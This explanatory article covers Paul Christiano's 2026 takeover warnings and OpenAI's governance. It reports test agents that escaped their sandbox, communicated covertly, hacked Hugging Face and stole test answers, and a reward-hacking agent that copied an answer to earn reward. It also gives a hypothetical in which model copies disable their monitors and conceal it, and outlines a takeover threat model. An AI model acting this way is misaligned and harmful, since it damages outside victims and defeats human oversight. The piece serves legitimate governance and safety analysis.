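# Paul Christiano's November 2026 warnings of AI takeover while on the OpenAI Foundation board

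## Paul Christiano, OpenAI's two boards and the summer of 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a director of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, warned that AI systems might take control from humans within three years, and possibly within one. He spoke at a lecture series in Toronto and then in a podcast interview, and said he was speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

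Christiano worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for about four years, and since September 2026 he has sat on the committee that oversees safety across the organisation. His influence in that role is hard to judge from the headlines, because OpenAI has two boards and he has a vote on only one.

### Career and early estimates

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system and then look at how it behaves, rather than writing its goals into its code. At OpenAI he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that helped turn language models into usable assistants. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train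 the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021. He explained on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment and that OpenAI was not the best place for it (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). On that account, he did not leave in protest. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and later moved into government.

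Christiano's government work has been at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Under two administrations, he has worked on evaluating the most capable models, including for abilities that matter to national security. He stayed on as a senior adviser at CAISI when he joined OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from evaluations of any company's models, which make up much of the work the announcement credits him with.

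He has used three more terms throughout his statements since then. An AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and people cannot stop them. Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at almost everything. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress that is self-reinforcing because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained how he thinks these fit together. If AI systems can do all the work of AI research, any improvement in training methods yields more and better automated researchers, who find further improvements. This loop could slow down because each discovery may take more effort than the last, and because experiments need computing power, which does not multiply just because the researchers do. Christiano called the existing evidence very uncertain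 but thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, he wrote, six months could bring more algorithmic progress (better training methods rather than more computing power or data) than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models. He believes superintelligence would follow.

For rapid progress to lead to a takeover, AI systems would also need goals that conflict with people's. Christiano pointed to a possible source of such goals in the way companies train AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An agent trained to get as much reward as possible might come to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what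 it has done, where those behaviors go along with reward. If people build superintelligence before they can align it more robustly, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and thinks most people could then die. Someone could share the worry about reward and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. If research hits steep diminishing returns, people would have more time to find and fix badly aligned systems before those systems surpassed them.

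Christiano had given earlier estimates in an April 2023 interview with the podcast *Bankless*. He spoke of a "10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" in which many or most people die, as Bove reported. He also said that the chance of "doom", a vaguer term, might rise to 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level. Neither figure had a calendar date attached, while his 2026 estimates cover one year and three years, so the difference between the earlier and later figures doesn't show that he changed his mind.

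The danger he described in 2023 was also slower. He thought disaster would most likely come after people had deployed AI everywhere and come to depend on it, leaving them with no defence if all those systems turned on them. That spring, the computer scientist Perry Metzger expected years or decades to pass before AI could revolt against its makers, long enough for them to steer it. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Meta, replied to Metzger that it was "utterly impossible" for AI to develop uncontrollable abilities overnight. LeCun's objection hardly applies to the gradual scenario Christiano had in mind at the time, but it is much more relevant to the intelligence explosion Christiano wrote about in 2026.

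### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research on a larger scale. OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business, which develops and sells the models, became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests other than its shareholders'.

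The Foundation controls the PBC through special voting rights rather than a majority stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, only the Foundation holds these rights, which let it appoint every member of the PBC's board and replace directors at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the PBC, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors owned the other 47%.

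OpenAI's published percentage still dates from that closing, and *The New York Times* was using it in December 2026. By then the newspaper had obtained the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The filing, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), valued the Foundation's equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of that year, with rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, gave a value close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also stands to receive significant additional shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its charitable budget therefore depends on the commercial success of the company it supervises, and a director's vote to hold the company back may also shrink the endowment.

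The two boards have mostly the same members. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two chief executives to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial services company BNY. Christiano followed in September. The table lists the members after his appointment.

| Person | Foundation board | OpenAI Group PBC board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair |
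| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Director | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | Director | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Director | Non-voting observer |
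| Paul Christiano | Director | Non-voting observer |

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company it is meant to control. OpenAI says the overlap keeps mission and commercial success together and avoids "fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain regard it as one of the nonprofit's biggest obstacles to independent oversight, and add that OpenAI features both Nubank and BNY as customers on its website. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI promised that within a year a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Ten months later, the group complained that OpenAI had still not named one. Christiano's combination of seats fits the description of the promised director.

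The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the body that matters most for his warnings. It is a committee of the Foundation's board, but it also oversees safety and security at the PBC and can hold back a model's release. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Fortune (2024) reported that the other members in September 2024 were D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If none of them has left since, Christiano is the fifth, and three of the five also have a vote on the PBC's board.

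Christiano is a voting director of the Foundation, a voting member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards as a director, but the OpenAI Foundation's notice states that he has no vote at the PBC. The November headlines that called him an "OpenAI board member", including Wilkins's (2026) *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, are accurate only if "OpenAI" means the Foundation.

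Fortune reported that Kolter has "full observation rights" under the agreement with California's attorney general, so he may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The Foundation also gave Christiano the title of observer but did not specify what rights come with it. He has one of eleven votes when the Foundation chooses or removes the PBC's directors, but he has no vote on the decisions those directors make and can act only through the Foundation or the SSC.

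### The summer of 2026

The committee faced an emergency less than two months before Christiano joined. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed in July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using what it described as a highly isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in, and took them from the company's production database. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and left off the safeguards it applies to its products,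 because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The attack lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 separate actions. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

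Hugging Face was one of several outside victims. In late July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests, though it had found nothing else as severe. The August report mentioned a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's case arguably the worst of these in scope, sophistication and impact.

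People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. In May an internal team noticed some agents using the improvised message channel and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. In its August report the company conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

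Accounts differ on who caught the agents. In July OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. Not For Private Gain object that the company took a week to realise its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. Both could be right, because a security team can notice something odd on its own network without connecting it to a break-in elsewhere.

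None of this was a takeover or an attempt at one. OpenAI's explanation, that the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, fits the theft of the test answers. But Christiano's argument requires only that agents pursue reward by means their developers never intended, not that they want power for its own sake. OpenAI's investigators found that training may have encouraged such behavior. Axios described one case in which an agent was supposed to recreate a program but broke through to the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. In his September statement, Christiano cited "recent incidents" as public evidence that the danger was more than theoretical.

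OpenAI's released products have more safeguards than the model in this episode had, so the episode probably overstates what those products would do. But companies run their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them, and testing a model's maximum ability requires removing some safeguards. At that stage the developer relies on containment and on staff who respond to alarms, and in this case both failed.

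In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. OpenAI placed its own review under the SSC's oversight and said it was briefing the committee regularly on new controls. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee, which Christiano had not yet joined, about the May and June escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

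## The October 2025 agreements and the powers of the safety committee

The SSC's authority over OpenAI's business rests largely on promises OpenAI made in October 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, so that they would not oppose its restructuring. Both had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. Bonta's office supervises charities that hold assets in California. Jennings represents the beneficiaries of charities in Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit, and in this case those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

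### The promises to California and Delaware

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves any dispute over it, and neither side can end it without the other's consent. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" a day later, after a review of just over a year, and made it conditional on a list of commitments. The two sets of safety commitments are nearly identical.

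Both agreements bar the directors from considering profit in safety decisions. Delaware law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. For "safety and security issues", OpenAI agreed to replace that balance with a rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The California text extends the rule to everything the SSC's members decide in that role. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) cites the certificate as filed and confirms that the rule is in it. The group called the rule critical but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission may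 conflict, such as lobbying.

The rule excludes one kind of reason but does not settle how cautious the directors should be, because people disagree about what would benefit humanity. One director might believe that delay will lead to deaths that AI-designed medicines could have prevented. Another might believe that OpenAI can make AI go well only by staying ahead of less careful rivals, which takes revenue. The rule permits both arguments because they are about the mission, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a director who made them was really thinking about the share price. No court has yet interpreted the rule.

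There is also a good argument that the mission permits OpenAI to slow down. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Both attorneys general also secured a role for the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this promise is missing from the PBC's certificate, so it does not legally bind the company. A director who wants to vote for delay can still cite it as evidence that the vote serves the mission.

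The agreements protect the SSC's independence mainly through its chair. The committee must stay with the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the PBC. As chair, Kolter may observe meetings of the PBC's board, and California's memorandum extends this right to the board's committees. The rules for the chair don't apply to the other members, so three of the five can also vote on the PBC's board.

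*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, accepts that Christiano's appointment fulfilled the promise of a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. California's wording leaves a small doubt because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Jennings's office described the same commitment without the word "current".

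The attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of changes to OpenAI's structure, but not of dangers in its models. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority. It must also give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a weakening of its own special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware receives advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

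OpenAI promised California that senior people from the PBC would be available to meet every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, to provide timely information about operations and progress towards the mission. It did not promise that SSC members would attend. The agreements do not require OpenAI to tell either attorney general about an escaped agent or a split vote in the SSC, although California's AI safety law, SB 53, separately requires developers to report some serious incidents to the state.

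### Release, training and use inside the company

Under the memorandum, the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by stopping a model's release, and it can do so when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit that release. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough. Staff assess whether a model has reached a set level of capability in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research, and the level determines which safeguards OpenAI must have in place. The committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds permit is useful because they cover only the dangers that OpenAI foresaw when it wrote them. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, and that the framework did not mention this power.

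Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

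This testimony weakens a criticism that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made when the restructuring closed. He called the Foundation's control "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The two delays are some evidence that it has, but the public does not know which models they affected, how long they lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result. Kolter also spoke of requests, while the memorandum gives the committee authority to "require" measures. OpenAI accepted those requests, so they are little evidence of what would happen if it refused one.

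All these examples concern releases. It is less clear whether the SSC can stop training, research or internal use, and the answer depends on two paragraphs of the memorandum.

One of the agreements gives the committee oversight of safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development ordinarily includes training and research, so the committee can review how OpenAI carries them out. In the same paragraph, OpenAI promised a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security "as described above". If that phrase refers back to development and deployment, the committee could refuse to approve a training run. But the right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. The committee's publicly known practice was to review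 releases, and Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

The other paragraph contains the power to require mitigations "up to and including" halting a release. That phrase usually marks the top of a scale, so the PBC's lawyers could argue that the committee can't order a halt to a training run, which is a more drastic step. The SSC's lawyers could reply that a right to approve how OpenAI develops models means little if the committee can't withhold approval. They could also argue that the company already accepts halting development as a safety measure, because its Preparedness Framework, as Not For Private Gain reads it, calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability.

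It is also unclear whether "deployment" includes internal use. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI deploys internally, which suggests that the company counts use by its own staff as deployment. But the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower policy that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, deals largely with models deployed outside the company.

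The contract that contains the approval right and the nonprofit board's written resolution of 15 September 2024, which set out the SSC's authority, could settle much of this. OpenAI has published neither, though it had to give the contract to Bonta's office. Under the public text, the committee has oversight of everything OpenAI does to build and run models. It can clearly stop a release, and it can arguably stop the other work it oversees. No court has ruled on the limits of that power.

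Suppose, for example, that OpenAI trains a model that is exceptionally good at AI research. Instead of selling it, the company uses 100,000 copies internally to design a successor. Some of the copies switch off the software that monitors them and hide what they have done. Managers notice, but decide the problem is under control and let the work continue.

The committee might not find out. OpenAI is not planning a release, so nobody prepares the evidence that the SSC would examine before one. Kolter is entitled to any safety information that goes to the PBC's board, but that doesn't help if managers haven't told the board.

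If an employee told him, the power to halt a release would not help, because there is no release to halt. A majority of the committee could still demand that OpenAI restore the monitoring, cut the copies off from the internet and run fewer of them. That demand would have a firm basis, since these are safety measures in the development of a model. An order to stop using the model altogether would rely on the broader, disputed reading of the committee's powers.

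If the PBC refused, the Foundation would have to enforce its contract in court or replace the PBC's directors. Either step would presumably need a majority of the Foundation's board, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the PBC's board. The attorneys general could sue, but lawsuits take months or years, and Christiano thinks six months of fully automated research could be enough for an intelligence explosion.

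OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so a veto over releases could not have prevented it, though oversight of development might have. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Not For Private Gain reported that the company acknowledged these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The committee could have insisted on them if it had known they were off. The group argues that the attorneys general meant the agreements to cover exactly this kind of decision about how to test and supervise an unreleased model. That is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI has not publicly accepted it.

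### What one director can do

Christiano's options also depend on the Foundation's internal rules. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, contains the nonprofit's bylaws from January 2016. OpenAI must have changed these bylaws since, because they limit the board to seven directors and it now has eleven, so they are only a guide to the present rules. The table applies the 2016 bylaws and the 2025 agreements to Christiano's position.

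| Option | Whose agreement he needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Nobody's to cast it; a majority of those present to win | He has one vote of eleven on the board and one on the SSC |
| Demand information | Nobody's for the Foundation's own records; the PBC's or a majority of the Foundation's board for the PBC's | Most of the technical evidence belongs to the PBC |
| Ask the SSC to act | One other member's to call a meeting; a majority of those present to decide | The PBC may dispute the committee's authority |
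| Record dissent | Nobody's | The minutes are confidential |
| Go to the attorneys general | Nobody's | They decide whether to act, and he may face a claim over confidentiality |
| Resign and say why | Nobody's | He loses his vote and his access, and must still keep confidences |

Under the 2016 bylaws, any two directors can call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice by phone or email, and committees follow the same procedure. Christiano and Kolter could therefore convene the SSC within two days. But if all five members attended, they would need a third vote, which would have to come from someone who also sits on the PBC's board. Three members make a quorum, so if only one other member attended, Christiano and Kolter could outvote that person.

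Information is harder to get. The 2016 bylaws let every director examine the nonprofit's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. Delaware's corporation statute gives directors the same right, and they can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to enforce it. But the records Christiano would most want to see, such as test results, training logs and incident reports, belong to the PBC, a separate corporation.

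The Foundation, as an organisation, has a strong claim to that material. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised that the PBC would give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A director can't use this right alone, so Christiano would have to persuade the board or rely on Kolter to share what he receives as chair.

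The committee has the same difficulty with staffing. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the PBC, and doubted that part-time directors could do the work alone. The memorandum requires the PBC to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, so somebody at the Foundation has to ask. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this requirement when it claims that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff the committee. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A director who wanted the SSC to have its own engineers would have to persuade a board whose chair sees safety as the PBC's job.

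A director who presses too hard can also be removed. Under the 2016 bylaws, the directors are the nonprofit's only members, and the members may remove a director with or without cause. A majority can do so by signing written consents, without a meeting or warning, which takes six signatures on a board of eleven. A majority of the directors can also decide who sits on a committee.

The PBC's other investors have no such power over Christiano. Not For Private Gain found that the certificate lets shareholders with two-thirds of the votes dismiss up to a third of the PBC's board in any twelve months, but he is not a PBC director. They could put pressure on the nine colleagues he needs to persuade, but even that would be difficult. If shares carry equal votes and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favor.

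His departure might also cause trouble for OpenAI because it would leave Kolter as the only director who serves solely on the Foundation's board. The agreements set a date by which the Foundation had to have a second such director, but they do not specify how long it must keep one. The attorneys general could therefore argue that OpenAI had broken its promise, and OpenAI could argue that it had already fulfilled it.

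A director can approach the attorneys general without anyone's permission, and they have the power to investigate. Bonta's office opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November it sued the Foundation and the PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas mostly with already public material and heavily redacted messages. If that is true, a director who has seen the full record could tell investigators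 a good deal.

The lawsuit rests on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, not on a claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement. The state wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The court may therefore rule on how OpenAI tests unreleased models without settling what the SSC is allowed to stop.

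The case also puts Christiano in an awkward position. The complaint quotes a sentence from his September statement, about the risk of catastrophic loss of control, and attributes it to "current and former employees" of OpenAI. If he volunteered information to Bonta's office now, he would be helping the opposing side in a lawsuit against the organisation whose board he sits on. He might be right to do so, but he would need his own lawyer.

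### A director's duties

Delaware has no separate code for nonprofit corporations, so its General Corporation Law covers them, with some adjustments. Most of the duties that judges have developed for business directors also apply to nonprofit directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a charitable corporation also have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The court also said that judges should not second-guess these directors' valid decisions any more than they would those of business directors. In the memorandum, OpenAI acknowledged that the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public.

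The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Courts find a breach only when directors are grossly negligent, and a corporation's certificate can exempt them from paying damages even then. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. Christiano may have less of this protection than his colleagues because he has spent his career on alignment and could doubt a safety report that reassures them. A director who doesn't believe a report can hardly claim to have relied on it.

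The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's purpose, not for their own or anyone else's benefit. Nine of the Foundation's directors also have duties to the PBC. On safety, the two sets of duties should match, because both boards must consider only the mission. On other matters they may conflict. OpenAI promised California that these directors would take yearly training on the subject, provided by outside lawyers and the PBC's compliance chief. Christiano's position is simpler because he has no vote at the PBC.

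The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle charges over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have caught the scheme. The Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention, and that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a board fails in this duty if it sets up no reporting system or consciously ignores what its system reveals. The court treated both failures as disloyalty, so a company's certificate of incorporation can't excuse directors from paying damages for them.

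Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, but they have done better when the failure concerned safety that was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Neither ruling found the directors liable.

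OpenAI has a committee devoted to safety, which those boards lacked. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that its members saw warning signs and consciously did nothing. The escapes in May and June 2026 would be obvious examples of such signs, if anyone reported them to the committee. Christiano joined later, but he has written publicly that he considers a catastrophe possible in the very near term, so he could not plausibly claim after one that he had been unaware of the danger.

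It is unclear how far these cases apply to the Foundation. Delaware courts developed the doctrine in shareholder lawsuits, and the Foundation has no shareholders, so an attorney general or a fellow director would have to sue instead. Successful claims also tend to involve companies that broke the law or neglected safety in a regulated industry. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages, because it regarded those losses as ordinary business risk. Training a dangerous AI system may not break any law until something goes wrong. No court has decided whether a charity's directors can breach the duty of oversight by tolerating that kind of risk.

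A director's duty of loyalty includes confidentiality, which limits what Christiano can disclose. He can give his opinion of AI in general and support it with public evidence. If he published the test results of an unreleased model, OpenAI could accuse him of breaching his duty, and Delaware law has no general exception for a director who believes the public is in danger. He could offer the unusual defence that the corporation exists to benefit humanity, and OpenAI could answer that the whole board, not one member, judges what that mission requires. No Delaware court has ruled on either argument for a company like OpenAI. Disclosure to an attorney general would be easier to defend than disclosure to a newspaper, because Jennings represents the Foundation's beneficiaries and Bonta supervises its charitable assets.

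A director who believes that catastrophe is likely may feel obliged to do more than these duties require. The law requires Christiano to act in good faith on what he knows, which means asking for the evidence, raising the problem with the committee, voting according to his judgment and objecting when the answers are poor. It does not require him to win the argument or to warn the public. He would come much closer to breaching his duties by keeping quiet to preserve good relations with his colleagues than by speaking up and failing to persuade them.

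Resigning would not always satisfy Christiano's legal duties, either. At a 2013 hearing about Puda Coal, whose chairman had allegedly transferred the company's main business to himself, the head of the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against independent directors who had quit after finding out. He said that resigning could itself breach a director's duty in some circumstances. A director who left OpenAI after exhausting every other option would have a much better case than those directors did. But most of these duties are enforced through lawsuits after the harm, which might be impossible after an AI takeover.

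## The September 2026 appointment and first warning

On 9 September 2026, the day his appointment became public, Christiano posted a personal statement on his blog and on LessWrong. He wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

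He also wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The two positions are consistent if he thinks every leading developer is falling short and doesn't want to rank them. But the second also let him avoid judging OpenAI's own record, seven weeks after the company admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. He referred only to "recent incidents" and did not name the company responsible.

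### The estimates of 4% and 15%

In a footnote, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He called these figures "all-things-considered", meaning that they already allow for the ways people may respond, such as slowing down or fixing the problem in time. His estimates would presumably have been higher if he had assumed that developers would press on regardless. He added that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and showed roughly how big he thought the problem was. He did not claim to have a model that could produce "precise or stable estimates".

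Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the risk grows. A steady risk of 4% a year would total about 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk would have to be about 6% in each of the second and third years, assuming people were still in control at the start of that year. The difference is small for numbers this rough, but it fits his view of the timing. He thought full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years, and that an intelligence explosion might follow within six months. For both to happen by September 2027, automation would have to arrive near the early end of his range.

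Both estimates are for losing control, not for extinction. Christiano wrote that most people could die if they permanently lost control of superintelligence, but he didn't give a probability for that. News coverage set his warning beside estimates of extinction risk. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) paired it with a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable". Hinton was echoing a comment by a senior alignment scientist at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) mentioned fears of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Christiano's 15% is for a broader kind of disaster over a much shorter period, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict one another.

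Semafor also described Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, which is a fair account of his place among safety researchers. For years he was the best-known alternative to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought alignment was so hard it would need new theoretical foundations. Christiano thought researchers had a reasonable chance of aligning systems built with existing methods, but he always took the danger seriously. In a 2016 essay he was already "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble, and in 2023 he estimated a 10 to 20% chance of takeover. The bigger change by 2026 was in how soon he thought a takeover could happen.

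### His reasons for joining

Christiano shared some of his premises with OpenAI itself. The company had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, well within his own range. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry doubted that rapid self-improvement was compatible with safe development, and that a recent post on the subject by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had resonated with him. OpenAI's leaders would therefore struggle to dismiss his scenario as an outsider's fantasy, though they could still disagree about how likely it is or whether OpenAI should slow down before its competitors do.

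Christiano joined because he thought that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk." He also wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, which OpenAI can't provide alone. But he thought leading developers could do a lot by themselves and make wider agreements easier to reach. They could improve their safety measures, "including slowing development as necessary", share evidence about the risks and about how well their measures work, and help to write common standards.

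This is a plausible theory of what a safety director could achieve. The SSC oversees safety practices, so Christiano can argue inside it for better safeguards and for publishing more evidence. The committee might not be able to order slower development, because its authority over training is disputed. Common standards depend on other companies, over which he has no authority.

Christiano was encouraged that the other members of the SSC, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking these issues seriously. But he wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and all other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

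The SSC's known record does poorly by that standard, because outsiders can't check the details of the two delays that Kolter described in court. They can check more about the Hugging Face attack, because in August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released what Financial News called the first independent audit findings on it. METR grew out of an evaluation project that Christiano started at the Alignment Research Center, so he has a history with the auditors too. Still, METR is outside OpenAI, and its published findings give people something to examine besides the word of OpenAI's directors.

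### What the Foundation wanted from him

Bret Taylor, the boards' chair, said Christiano's government experience and technical judgment would strengthen the board's oversight and the SSC's work. He praised Christiano's research as "focused on the hardest questions posed by increasingly capable systems". In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation credited Christiano with taking seriously the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and with being "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". It added that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

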